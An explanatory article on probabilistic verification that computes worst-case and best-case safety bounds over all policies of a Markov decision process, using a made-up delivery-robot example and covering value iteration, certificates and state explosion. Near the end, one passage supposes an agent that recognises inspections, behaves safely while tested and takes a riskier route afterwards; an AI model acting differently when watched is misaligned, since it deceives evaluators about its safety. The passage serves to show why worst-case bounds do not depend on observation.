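# Safety bounds over all agent policies, compared with evaluating one policy

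## What does it mean to bound safety over every policy?

In probabilistic verification, the branch of computer science that calculates how likely a system is to meet its requirements, a safety bound over all policies is a limit on the probability that an agent stays safe, whatever it does. The agent may be a robot, a program or a trained neural network, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. An analyst models the situations that can arise in the agent's surroundings, the actions open to the agent in each, and the chances of what follows. From that model, software computes the lowest and highest probabilities of staying safe that any policy could produce, without anyone having to run the agent or look inside it.

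The more familiar way to judge safety is to evaluate only the policy that the agent follows. An evaluator puts that policy into the same model or tries it out in practice, and gets a single probability for it.

### A robot with two routes

In an example with made-up numbers, a delivery robot has to reach a goal by a long route or a short one. The long route gets it there safely with probability 0.98; otherwise it crashes. The short route leads straight to the goal with probability 0.5, and to each of two patches of bad ground, A and B, with probability 0.25. On a patch, the robot can brake or continue. In A, braking is safe with probability 0.9 and continuing with probability 0.4. In B, these probabilities are swapped.

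This description is already a Markov decision process (MDP). *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the probabilistic model checker Storm, which is software that computes probabilities from a model, gives the standard definition. An MDP has a finite set of states $S$, an initial state $s_0$, a finite set of actions, and a transition function $P$, where $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. Not every action is available in every state. For example, the robot cannot choose a route once it stands on a patch. A question about safety also needs a set $U$ of unsafe states. The robot's model has five states (start, A, B, goal and crash), and $U$ contains only the crash.

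"Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. If the robot's brakes wore out with use, the analyst would therefore have to include brake wear in the state.

### From a policy to a probability

A policy makes the choices that the MDP leaves open. Bao, Sakaue and Watanabe (2026), in *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, define a policy $\pi$ broadly, as a function that takes the whole history $h$ of states and actions so far and returns a probability $\pi(a \mid h)$ for each next action $a$. This definition covers an agent that chooses at random, as well as one that behaves well for a thousand steps and then stops. The literature also uses other names for a policy. Bao and colleagues write "scheduler", others write "strategy", and Kwiatkowska and Parker, in *Advances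 in Probabilistic Model Checking*, prefer "adversary", which hints at how they use it.

A much simpler kind is the memoryless deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) covers only this kind, because a neural network that reads the current state and picks the action with the largest output is such a policy.

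Once a policy fixes every action, only chance remains. The result is the induced Markov chain, a process without choices. Its transition probabilities come from multiplying the policy's probability for an action by the model's probability for what the action leads to:

$$P^{\pi}(h,\; h\,a\,s') = \pi(a \mid h)\cdot P(\mathrm{last}(h), a, s')$$

Here $\mathrm{last}(h)$ is the state in which the history $h$ ends, and $h\,a\,s'$ is $h$ extended by the action $a$ and the state $s'$. In general, the states of this chain are histories, of which there can be infinitely many. Kwiatkowska and Parker point out that for a memoryless policy, the chain shrinks to the size of the original MDP.

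Suppose the robot has learned a policy that takes the short route and always brakes. The Markov chain induced by this learned policy has two paths that end in a crash. One goes through A and has probability 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025, and the other goes through B and has probability 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. The total probability of a crash is 0.175, so the learned policy stays safe with probability 0.825.

That last subtraction is part of the definition. The safety probability of a policy $\pi$ over a horizon of $H$ steps is the probability that the run never enters an unsafe state:

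$$p(\pi) = \Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(s_t \notin U \text{ for all } t \le H) = 1 - \Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(s_t \in U \text{ for some } t \le H)$$

*Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, by Abate, Prandini and colleagues, gives both the probability that a run enters $U$ and the probability that it does not, and shows that the two ways of calculating them always agree. The two probabilities must add up to one because every run either enters $U$ or does not. The value for a given policy $\pi$ is written $p(\pi)$.

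### The lowest and the highest value

The robot can choose between two actions in each of three states, so it has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 memoryless deterministic policies.

| Route | In A | In B | Safety probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Brake | Brake | 0.98 |
| Long | Brake | Continue | 0.98 |
| Long | Continue | Brake | 0.98 |
| Long | Continue | Continue | 0.98 |
| Short | Brake | Continue | 0.95 |
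| Short | Brake | Brake | 0.825 |
| Short | Continue | Continue | 0.825 |
| Short | Continue | Brake | 0.70 |

Four of the eight policies differ only in what the robot would do on patches it never reaches, so they share the value 0.98. On the short route, the value depends on how well the robot's reactions fit the ground. It is 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.95 if the robot reacts correctly on both patches, and 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.70 if it reacts incorrectly on both.

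The worst-case bound is the lowest safety probability over all policies, and the best-case bound is the highest:

$$p_{\text{worst}} = \inf_{\pi} p(\pi) = 1 - \sup_{\pi} \Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(\text{reach } U)$$

$$p_{\text{best}} = \sup_{\pi} p(\pi) = 1 - \inf_{\pi} \Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(\text{reach } U)$$

For the robot, the worst-case bound is 0.70 and the best-case bound is 0.98, a gap of 0.28. The learned policy's value, 0.825, falls between them.

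Analysts usually ask a model checker for the probability of reaching a bad state, so in practice they use the right-hand sides of the two formulas, where the maximum and minimum switch roles. The worst-case bound on safety is one minus the *maximum* probability of a crash, which is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 here. The best-case bound is one minus the minimum probability of a crash, which is 1 − 0.02 = 0.98.

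Eight policies are far fewer than all policies. The robot might choose its route at random, or brake only some of the time. Let $q$ be the probability that it takes the long route, $a$ the probability that it brakes in A, and $b$ the probability that it brakes in B. A little algebra gives the safety probability of every such robot:

$$p = 0.98\,q + (1-q)\,\bigl[\,0.825 + 0.125\,(a-b)\,\bigr]$$

The term in square brackets is between 0.70 and 0.95, so the whole expression is between 0.70 and 0.98. Memory makes no difference in this model because only one history leads to each patch. In larger models, many histories can lead to the same state, but memoryless deterministic policies are still enough to attain both the maximum and minimum probabilities of reaching or avoiding a set of states, as Gross notes. The next section explains how an algorithm finds those policies without listing every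 policy.

The formulas use "inf" and "sup" because, in some models, policies can get ever closer to a bound without any policy reaching it. Abate and colleagues must allow for this because their states include continuous quantities such as temperature, and their controls may be continuous too. They show that a safest policy always exists when there are finitely many control inputs. In a finite MDP, both bounds are therefore the values of actual policies. For example, a robot that takes the short route, continues in A and brakes in B crashes three times in ten.

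Verifiers often check safety against a threshold, usually written in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a notation for requirements such as "the robot collides with probability at most 0.01". According to Kwiatkowska and Parker, an MDP meets such a requirement only if it holds under every policy, so the checker compares the threshold with the worst value. In the example, "the robot avoids a crash with probability at least 0.7" is true, but raising the threshold to 0.9 makes it false, although five of the eight policies would still satisfy it.

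A safety probability also depends on where the run starts and how long it lasts. From patch A, the robot's bounds are 0.4 and 0.9. Its runs end after at most two decisions, so any horizon of two or more steps gives the same bounds, but an agent that keeps working has no such limit. If every step has a 1% chance of harm under every policy, the agent gets through a hundred steps safely with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and its safety probability over an unlimited horizon is zero. With a fixed horizon, the safest action may also depend on how many steps remain. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (2023) proves that the safest policy still needs only the current state and step number, without randomness or a record of the past. Including the step number in the state therefore makes the policy memoryless again.

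The definition also combines all harms into a single probability. Bao and colleagues instead give each kind of catastrophe (a collision, a fall, a loss of communication) its own probability and set a requirement on all of them jointly. In their small example, one action leads to each of two failures with probability 0.005, while the other leads to the first failure with probability 0.009 and to the second with probability 0.001. The total is 0.01 either way, so every policy has a safety probability of 0.99 and the gap is zero. But if the system runs twice under the same choice of action, the probability that both runs end in the same failure is 0.00005 for the first action and 0.000082 for the second. The safety probability alone does not reflect this difference, which matters to anyone concerned about repeated failures of one kind.

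### Why the agent's choices stay open

An MDP treats two kinds of uncertainty differently. The model includes probabilities when the analyst knows them, as with brakes that hold nine times in ten on a certain kind of ground. Otherwise, it lists the possible actions without assigning them probabilities. This is called nondeterminism, and Kwiatkowska and Parker give unknown environments as one of its main uses. Lecture slides from PRISM, another widely used model checker, give the example of a security protocol facing an unknown attacker, where nobody has statistics on what the attacker will do next.

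An analyst who has not seen the learned policy could guess that the robot chooses each action with probability one half. This assumption turns the MDP into a Markov chain with a safety probability of 0.9025, which is correct for a robot that chooses between its actions with equal probability. The learned policy is considerably less safe, and the analyst would have no grounds for preferring 0.9025 to any other value between the bounds.

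The same open choices can also stand for decisions that the analyst does control. Křetínský (2021), in lectures at the Technical University of Munich, separates a controllable setting, where someone is looking for good decisions, from an uncontrollable one, where other parts of the system or the outside world determine the decisions. A designer who will write the robot's controller can aim for the best-case bound of 0.98, while a site manager who must admit a robot with unknown software needs to plan with the worst-case bound of 0.70. Bao and colleagues take the manager's position in requiring safety for "every way of resolving the choices", because the component that makes those choices may be unknown or adversarial. The minimum covers both malicious and clumsy robots, so the manager does not have to decide which kind the robot is.

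### Where the idea came from

In computer science, Kwiatkowska and Parker trace the first algorithms for probabilistic model checking to the 1980s. Those methods mostly checked whether a property held with probability exactly one or exactly zero, and numerical probabilities came later. *Markov Decision Processes and Regular Events* (Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, 1990) combined MDPs with requirements on whole sequences of events. *Model checking of probabilistic and nondeterministic systems* (Bianco and de Alfaro, 1995) then extended the checking of PCTL-style requirements to systems with both chance and open choices, which is the setting of the two bounds. Tools that could handle industrial problems followed only in the 2000s. Volk and colleagues now describe questions about every policy, or about the existence of some policy, as standard model-checking queries.

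Control engineers design the policy themselves, so they began by looking for the safest one. In 2006 Amin, Abate and colleagues, in *Reachability Analysis for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, recast safety verification as an optimal control problem, which means finding the inputs that maximize or minimize some quantity. Two years later Abate and colleagues developed the theory and applied it to a heating system in which several rooms lose warmth at random rates and only one heater can run at a time. The controller must decide at each step which room to heat. The goal is to find the highest probability, over all control policies, that every room stays within its temperature range until the horizon. Abate and colleagues note that the corresponding question for a deterministic system has a yes-or-no answer, whereas the answer for a system involving chance is a probability.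 They call the policy that achieves the highest probability "maximally safe".

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications* (Huh and Yang, 2020) applies the control engineers' version to agents that learn by trial and error. It aims to learn the "maximal probability of safe operation" without knowing the transition probabilities beforehand. It uses this probability to identify the maximal safe set, which contains every state from which some policy keeps the probability of harm within a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.05, the robot's start qualifies because the long route carries a risk of only 0.02. Neither patch qualifies, because even the right reaction there fails one time in ten.

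## How are the best-case and worst-case probabilities computed?

A model checker computes the highest and lowest probabilities of reaching an unsafe state. It can work state by state because the risk in each state depends only on the available actions and the risks in the possible next states.

### The optimality equations

Let $x_s$ be the highest probability, over all policies, that a run from state $s$ ever enters the unsafe set $U$. These numbers satisfy the optimality equations, also known as Bellman equations:

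$$x_s = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \in U \\[2pt] \max\limits_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, x_{s'} & \text{if } s \notin U \end{cases}$$

The equations for the lowest probability are the same with a minimum in place of the maximum.

For the robot with two routes, an analyst can compute both bounds by hand, working backwards from the end of the run. The crash state has the value 1, and the goal, where the robot stays safely, has the value 0. On patch A, braking leads to a crash with probability 0.1 and continuing with probability 0.6, so the highest value is 0.6. On patch B the two probabilities are swapped, so the highest value is also 0.6. At the start, the long route has a crash risk of 0.02 and the short route has a risk of 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.30. The maximum is 0.30, so the worst-case bound on safety is 0.70. The best case uses the lowest values instead. Both patches then get 0.1,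 which gives the short route a risk of 0.05. The long route's risk is still 0.02, so the best-case bound is 0.98. Each bound takes three comparisons, one for each state in which the robot has a choice, and the same calculation gives the bounds for every starting state.

### Why the least solution is the right one

The equations can have more than one solution, and the true probabilities are the least one. At the goal, the robot's only move is to stay, so the equation there is $x_{\text{goal}} = x_{\text{goal}}$, which any number satisfies. Setting the probability to 1 in every state solves the whole system, but it would mean that the robot always crashes. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, point out that this false solution exists in every MDP.

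To see why, we can start with 1 in the unsafe states and 0 everywhere else, and repeatedly apply the right-hand side of the equations. After $n$ rounds, $x_s^{(n)}$ is the highest probability of a crash within $n$ steps. The starting values are no larger than those of any solution, and putting smaller numbers into the right-hand side never produces larger ones. The values therefore increase towards the true probabilities without exceeding any solution, so their limit is the least solution.

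Model checkers remove many false solutions before they calculate any probabilities. They treat the MDP as a graph of possible transitions, ignoring how likely each one is, and search backwards from $U$. A state that this search never reaches has no path to a crash, so its highest crash probability is 0. In the robot's model, the goal is such a state. For the lowest probability, model checkers look for states from which some policy is certain to avoid $U$. They start with all states outside $U$ and repeatedly delete any state in which every action might lead out of the remaining set. The states left at the end have a lowest crash probability of 0.

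*Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) describes graph analysis that also finds the states with probability 1, which leaves fewer values to compute numerically. Once the states with probability 0 are set to 0, the equations for the lowest probability have exactly one solution, but those for the highest probability may still have several because of loops.

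### Why memory and randomness cannot beat the bounds

The values $x_s^{(n)}$ also show why no policy can fall outside the bounds, however complicated it is. With no steps left, the claim is obvious: the agent is either in an unsafe state or not. Now suppose that no policy can exceed $x^{(n-1)}$ with $n-1$ steps to go, and take any policy $\pi$ in a safe state $s$ with $n$ steps to go. It picks its first action, perhaps at random. Whatever it does afterwards, including anything it does because it remembers that first step, is again a policy, starting from the next state $s'$. Its risk from there is at most $x_{s'}^{(n-1)}$. Therefore

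$$\Pr\nolimits^{\pi}_s(\text{reach } U \text{ within } n) \;\le\; \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, x_{s'}^{(n-1)} \;\le\; \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, x_{s'}^{(n-1)} \;=\; x_s^{(n)}$$

The second inequality holds because an average is never larger than the largest number being averaged. A policy that chooses randomly can only average over the available actions, and memory only changes which averages it takes. Letting $n$ grow extends the result to runs of any length. The same argument, with minima in place of maxima and the inequalities reversed, shows that no policy has a lower risk than the minimum.

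We still need to find simple policies that reach the two extremes. For the minimum, the policy takes a minimizing action in every state. Its crash probabilities are the least solution of its own equations. The minimum values also solve those equations, so the policy's risk cannot be higher than the minimum, and by the argument above it cannot be lower.

Choosing a policy that attains the maximum needs more care. Suppose a parked robot can wait, or drive off and crash with probability 0.3. Its highest crash probability is 0.3. A robot that always waits never crashes, even though waiting seems to be a maximizing action because it leads back to a state with the value 0.3. The worst policy must therefore choose a maximizing action that can bring the robot closer to $U$. Such an action exists in every state with a positive value, so a memoryless deterministic policy also attains the maximum. Volk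 and colleagues show that Storm can return the optimal policy together with the probability, so an analyst can see what the worst agent would do.

### From a huge list of policies to a linear program

A finite MDP has finitely many memoryless deterministic policies, so software could in principle evaluate them all, but 100 states with two actions each already give $2^{100}$ policies, or about $10^{30}$. Volk and colleagues use the example of Orchard, a children's board game in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. The players have a choice only when the die shows a basket, which lets them pick any kind of fruit that is left. Even so, the model, which has 22,469 states, has roughly $10^{1500}$ policies.

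A linear program, which minimizes or maximizes a sum under linear constraints, avoids the list. It has one variable per state and one constraint per available action:

$$\text{minimize } \sum_s x_s \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_s \ge \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, x_{s'} \;\text{ for every } s \notin U \text{ and every action } a$$

The program also fixes $x_s = 1$ in the unsafe states and $x_s = 0$ in the states with no path to them. The constraints make each value at least as large as the risk of every action, and minimizing the sum of the values lowers each one to the largest of those risks. On patch A, the constraints are $x_A \ge 0.1$ and $x_A \ge 0.6$, so the smallest allowed value is 0.6.

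Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues note in *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (2026) that solving this program takes polynomial time, while the more popular algorithms generally need exponential time in the worst case. One of these, policy iteration, starts with some policy, evaluates it, switches to a better action wherever there is one, and repeats until no switch helps. The other is value iteration, which is preferred in most tools because it usually works better on large models. After comparing all the algorithms on three sets of benchmarks, Hartmanns and colleagues recommend value iteration, or a variant called optimistic value iteration, as a default, with other methods for particular cases.

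### Value iteration and when to stop it

Value iteration is the repeated calculation that produced $x^{(n)}$ above. For the robot's highest risk, it runs as follows:

| Round | Start | A | B | Goal | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |

In round 1, only the long route seems dangerous at the start, because a crash on the short route takes two steps. Round 3 changes nothing, so the values are exact. But when a model contains loops, the values may keep rising forever by smaller and smaller amounts, so the software needs a stopping rule. Many tools have stopped once no value changes by more than a small tolerance, such as $10^{-6}$.

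This stopping rule can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose a patrol robot crashes on each round of its building with probability 0.0000004, finishes its shift safely with the same probability, and otherwise starts another round. The two endings are equally likely, so its crash probability is 0.5. Value iteration starts at 0 and moves to 0.0000004, a change smaller than the tolerance, so the software stops and reports a crash probability of 0.0000004. Because value iteration approaches the highest crash probability from below, stopping early makes the worst case look safer than it is.

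Baier, Klein and colleagues, in *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker* (2017), found this problem in working tools. On an MDP with 41 states and a true value of 0.5, PRISM returned about 0.1943, and another model checker, MRMC, returned 0. That MDP was designed to cause errors, but in a simplified model of an error handler taken from independent work, value iteration gave 0.3286 instead of the correct 0.6871. Results on standard benchmarks were much more accurate. Of 294 results, 67 missed the intended precision of $10^{-6}$, but only two were off by more than $10^{-3}$.

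### Closing in from both sides

Interval iteration, which Baier and colleagues credit to Haddad and Monmege, runs the same calculation from two starting points. One sequence starts at 0 and rises, and the other starts at 1 and falls, except in states whose value is already known. The true value always lies between them, so the software can stop when they are close enough. For the patrol robot, the first round gives a lower value of 0.0000004 and an upper value of 0.9999996, and so wide a gap shows that the calculation has barely begun. The method can be very slow even with three states, as it is here, where the two values take about 17 million rounds to come within $10^{-6}$ of each other.

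Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, prove a limit on the number of rounds. Let $\eta$ be the smallest transition probability in the model, and let $I$ be a number of steps within which every run has some chance of reaching a final outcome. That chance is at least $\eta^I$, whatever the policy, so after $kI$ rounds the two sequences differ by at most

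$$(1-\eta^{I})^{k}$$

This shrinks to zero as $k$ grows, and in practice the sequences usually meet much sooner.

The proof works only if every run eventually ends, which fails when an agent can stay in a loop forever. For the parked robot, the equation is $x = \max(x, 0.3)$. The lower sequence reaches 0.3 at once, but the upper one starts at 1 and stays there, because waiting always returns the robot to a state with value 1. An end component is a set of states and actions within which an agent can move around forever with no chance of leaving.

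Software has to remove end components before it computes the bounds, and it does so differently for each one. For the lowest crash probability, an agent in a safe end component can stay there, so the software merges all such components into one state with the value 0. For the highest, leaving a component may raise the crash probability, so the software shrinks each component to a single state and keeps only the actions that lead out of it. If no actions lead out, the value is 0. For the parked robot, this removes the option to wait, and both sequences converge to 0.3.

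*Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) gives another reliable stopping rule. It keeps the sequence that starts at 0 and also computes the probability that a target is still reachable after $k$ steps, which it uses to bound the risk the calculation could still be missing. Kohlen and colleagues mention that the published pseudocode has a subtle omission, which shows up on only one of the 78 models in a standard benchmark set.

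Rounding also introduces error because computers store probabilities with a limited number of digits. Kohlen and colleagues round the lower sequence down and the upper sequence up, so rounding can only widen the interval. Their proof, checked by computer from the mathematics down to low-level code, guarantees that the true probability lies between the code's two results. These rounded results are not guaranteed to be close together, but they were in all 49 benchmark runs.

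### Certificates that anyone can check

A user can avoid having to trust the software by asking it for a certificate, a set of numbers that a much simpler program can check. Chatterjee and colleagues developed certificates that work for every finite MDP. To prove an upper limit on the highest crash probability, the certificate gives one number $x_s$ between 0 and 1 for each state. The checker applies the right-hand side of the optimality equations once and checks whether any number increases. If none does, the numbers are at least as large as the least solution, so they are upper limits for every policy.

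For the robot, the certificate is 0.30 for the start, 0.6 for each patch, 0 for the goal and 1 for the crash. Checking each of the six choices once proves that every policy is safe with probability at least 0.70. The check doesn't depend on how the numbers were found, and it doesn't have to handle loops.

Lower limits on a crash probability are harder to certify because the equation can have false solutions. For example, someone might claim that the parked robot's highest crash probability is at least 0.9. Applying the equation once does not reveal the error, because waiting gives 0.9 again. The certificate must therefore also give a distance to $U$ for each state with a positive value, counting only actions that support the claimed value. Waiting is the only such action here, and it never leads to a crash, so no finite distance will pass the check. This extra work is not needed to show that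 no policy is less safe than the worst-case bound, which is the claim that matters most to someone facing an unknown agent.

Chatterjee and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove that valid certificates imply correct bounds, and generated a checker from the verified algorithms. The checker uses exact fractions to avoid rounding errors, and when it accepts a certificate, the bounds are correct for the MDP it received. The proof does not cover the software that builds the MDP from a description or the steps that export and read the files, so a mistake there could still lead to bounds that are correct for the wrong model.

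In experiments, Storm produced valid certificates for 396 of 447 benchmark problems, some about probabilities and some about expected costs or rewards. Policy iteration with exact arithmetic never produced an invalid certificate. Interval iteration produced many invalid certificates with ordinary rounding and fewer with directed rounding. Checking the certificates also exposed programming errors in the new code during development. With exact policy iteration, the verified checker roughly doubled the total time and caused some additional runs to exceed their time or memory limits.

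### Joint limits on several kinds of failure

The same kind of calculation can check, for every policy, the joint requirements that Bao and colleagues set on several kinds of failure. Each policy produces a list of probabilities $(p_1, \dots, p_d)$, one for each kind of failure, and the requirements define a safe region that must contain all these lists. The region must be convex, so that any mixture of two acceptable lists is acceptable, and lowering a probability must never make an acceptable list unacceptable.

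The method reduces this to a series of standard reachability problems. For each one, it gives every failure a weight $w_i$, with the weights adding up to one, and uses the model checker to find the largest value of $\sum_i w_i p_i$ over all policies. This is a reachability problem because the model can send failure $i$ to a common target with probability $w_i$. If the maximum is at most $u$, the query rules out every list of probabilities with $\sum_i w_i p_i > u$, since no policy can produce one. The requirement holds for every policy once all the remaining lists lie inside the safe region, and it fails if a query finds a policy outside that region.

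In the paper's two-action example, the failure probabilities $(p_1, p_2)$ are (0.005, 0.005) for the first action and (0.009, 0.001) for the second. Suppose the probability that two runs under the same policy end in the same failure, $p_1^2 + p_2^2$, may be at most 0.00009. A query with equal weights shows that $p_1 + p_2 \le 0.01$, but this still allows (0.01, 0), where the value is 0.0001. Two more queries, one for each failure alone, show that $p_1 \le 0.009$ and $p_2 \le 0.005$. The largest value in the remaining region is 0.000082, at (0.009, 0.001), so every policy meets the limit, including those that choose at random. If the limit were 0.00008, a policy that always takes the second action would exceed it.

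Every query analyses the whole MDP, so choosing the weights well saves time. Bao and colleagues compared several rules for choosing them on 24 problems with 4 to 10 kinds of failure, allowing up to 50 queries per problem. Their best rule queries in the direction where the safe region would have to grow by the largest proportion to cover everything not yet ruled out. It settled all 24 problems with 102 queries in about 140 seconds. An earlier rule based on ordinary distance used 305 queries, took nearly an hour, and left two problems undecided.

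### State explosion and the cost of computing

The time to solve a linear program grows polynomially with the number of states, but the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of variables in the model, a problem known as state explosion. A robot on a grid of 100 by 100 squares has 10,000 positions. Tracking one other vehicle on the grid requires up to $10^8$ states, and tracking two requires up to $10^{12}$. Adding battery levels, sensor faults or a step counter multiplies the number again.

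The calculation is quick for models of moderate size. Volk and colleagues solved the Orchard game, which has 22,469 states, in 0.015 seconds by value iteration, 0.018 seconds by optimistic value iteration and 0.24 seconds by policy iteration. With all three methods, the players' highest chance of winning came out at about 0.6314. Kohlen and colleagues used 49 benchmarks with between $10^6$ and $10^8$ states. Interval iteration solved each within ten minutes on a desktop processor with 128 GB of memory, not counting the time to build the model or remove end components.

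Generating certificates is practical only for smaller models. Chatterjee and colleagues usually generated one within a minute for models of up to $10^5$ states, but above $10^7$ states their software usually exceeded the 15-minute time limit, with 16 GB of memory available. The verified checker usually took less than 30 seconds on models of up to about $10^6$ states, and spent much of that time reading the files.

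Several techniques make larger models with a regular structure manageable. A decision diagram stores repeated parts of a model only once. In the Orchard game, it replaces a list of 44,954 transitions with a graph of 946 nodes. Bisimulation merges states that behave the same way, which removes 95% of the game's states without changing the answer. Baier and colleagues instead divide a model into groups of states that can all reach one another. They solve the groups one at a time, starting from the end, so that the software does not keep updating values that are already settled.

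## What do the bounds guarantee about an agent that nobody has tested?

A site manager who has a correct model of the delivery robot's surroundings, but knows nothing about its software, can be sure that a run stays safe with a probability between 0.70 and 0.98. The argument has four premises:

1. The model contains every state that matters for safety and every action that the agent can take.
2. The transition probabilities are right, and they depend only on the current state and action.
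3. Whatever the agent does, it follows some policy in the model.
4. No policy in the model has a safety probability below the worst-case bound or above the best-case bound.

It follows that the agent's own safety probability lies between the bounds.

### Does every agent follow a policy?

Calculating the bounds already proves premise 4. Premise 3 is less obvious, because a real agent may have a memory, a clock, a network connection and a person sending it instructions. In *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues require only that a policy choose among the actions available in the current state. We can therefore turn any agent into a policy by defining $\pi(a \mid h)$ as the probability that the agent takes action $a$ after the history $h$. If the agent's choice depends on something hidden, such as a secret instruction, $\pi$ averages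 over the possibilities. Every history then has the same probability under the agent as in the Markov chain induced by $\pi$, so the agent and the policy are equally safe.

The bounds hold only if the agent has no advance knowledge of chance events. Suppose a hostile robot on a patch of bad ground has two actions, one safe with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.4, and can sense which would end in a crash. If the outcomes are independent, both actions are safe with probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and in all other cases the robot can pick one that crashes. Its safety probability is therefore 0.36 on the patch, below the supposed minimum of 0.4, and 0.68 instead of 0.70 on the short route as a whole. The analyst can repair the model by including the sensor reading in the state.

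Premises 1 and 2 are claims about the world, so no calculation inside the model can prove them. A missing action or a wrong probability can make the bounds wrong. In *Automated Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, Kwiatkowska and Parker likewise say that their guarantees hold with respect to the model and the property that the analyst wrote down.

### Retraining, replacement and hostile intent

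The bounds depend only on the states, the actions and the transition probabilities, so they require no data about the agent. Retraining the agent or installing a competitor's software replaces one policy with another, and the minimum and maximum over all policies already cover both. But an update that also unlocks a higher top speed adds an action, so the analyst has to compute new bounds.

An agent may also change its behaviour during a run. Forejt and colleagues describe a system that can attempt a task by a safe procedure, which succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise starts again, or by a risky one, which succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise fails. One of their policies picks the risky procedure with probability 0.4 on the first attempt and always uses the safe one after that. It fails with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so its safety probability is 0.8. This lies between the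 two bounds, which are 1 for always using the safe procedure and 0.5 for using the risky one on the first attempt.

If an agent learns between runs, the bounds still apply to each run, whatever happened before it. Over ten deliveries, the robot avoids a crash with probability at least 0.70¹⁰, or about 0.028, even if it gets worse with experience. This is a weak guarantee, but it requires no assumption about how the robot learns.

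The worst-case bound also covers a hostile agent, because it is found by searching for the most harmful policy. Security researchers use this search to find attacks. Kwiatkowska and Parker mention a study that used probabilistic model checking to generate PIN-guessing attacks on hardware security modules, which are devices that protect secret codes.

An agent that recognises tests could mislead an evaluator who relies on them. For example, a robot might take the long route during every inspection, where its safety probability is 0.98, then take the short route afterwards and react wrongly on both patches. The evaluator would overestimate its safety by 0.28. The worst-case bound would still be correct, because it does not depend on observing the robot.

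### Three possible verdicts

To apply the bounds, the manager compares them with a required safety level. There are three possible verdicts:

| Required level | Position | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | Not above the worst-case bound, 0.70 | Every policy meets the requirement |
| 0.90 | Above 0.70 but not above 0.98 | It depends on the policy |
| 0.99 | Above the best-case bound, 0.98 | No policy meets the requirement |

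At 0.65, the manager can admit any robot that fits the model, without repeating the analysis when its software changes. Only the worst-case bound can justify admitting an untested agent. A high best-case bound proves that a safe policy exists, but the robot may follow a different one.

If the manager requires a 0.99 probability of avoiding a crash, she can reject every robot without examining any of them, because no software can meet that requirement on the current routes. The site's owner could repair the long route until its crash risk is at most 0.01. Huh and Yang's maximal safe set applies the same test to every starting state, by checking whether any policy can meet the required safety probability from there.

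At a threshold of 0.90, the bounds don't settle whether an untested robot passes. A robot that always takes the long route passes, while the learned policy, at 0.825, fails. A robot that reacts wrongly on both patches passes if its probability $q$ of taking the long route is at least $5/7$, because its safety probability is $0.98q + 0.70(1-q)$. To settle the question, the manager has to find out something about the robot or restrict what it can do.

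The method of Bao and colleagues returns UNSAFE if even one policy is unsafe, so that answer doesn't show whether a safe policy exists. It would return UNSAFE for both 0.90 and 0.99, although different software could solve the problem only for 0.90. The best-case bound distinguishes these two cases.

### Avoidable and unavoidable harm

The best-case bound also divides an agent's risk into a part that no policy could remove and a part that a better policy could:

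$$1 - p(\pi) = (1 - p_{\text{best}}) + (p_{\text{best}} - p(\pi))$$

The learned policy's total risk of 0.175 consists of 0.02 that is unavoidable and 0.155 that is avoidable. This division applies to probabilities and cannot classify individual crashes as avoidable or unavoidable. The learned policy never takes the long route, so none of its crashes are ones that the safest robot would have had. In medicine, the unavoidable part can be large. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) found that no treatment policy in a model of sepsis care could reduce the probability of low blood pressure below 0.5274.

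We can also trace the avoidable part to particular decisions by comparing the best-case bound before and after each one. The bound is 0.98 at the start and 0.95 once the robot chooses the short route, so this choice lowers it by 0.03. The robot brakes on patch A, which is the right reaction and causes no loss. On patch B it should continue, and braking lowers its chance of staying safe from 0.9 to 0.4. It reaches B with probability 0.25, so this mistake reduces the overall chance of staying safe by 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The two losses add up to 0.155. An engineer who has time to correct only one decision would gain more by correcting the braking on B.

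### Finding the decision at fault

Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, locate a learned policy's bad decisions using models that list the possible outcomes of each action without their probabilities. They call a state safe if some policy avoids failure from there whatever the outcomes. A safe state is a bug if the learned policy might fail from there. A fault is a decision that could take the agent from a safe state to an unsafe one.

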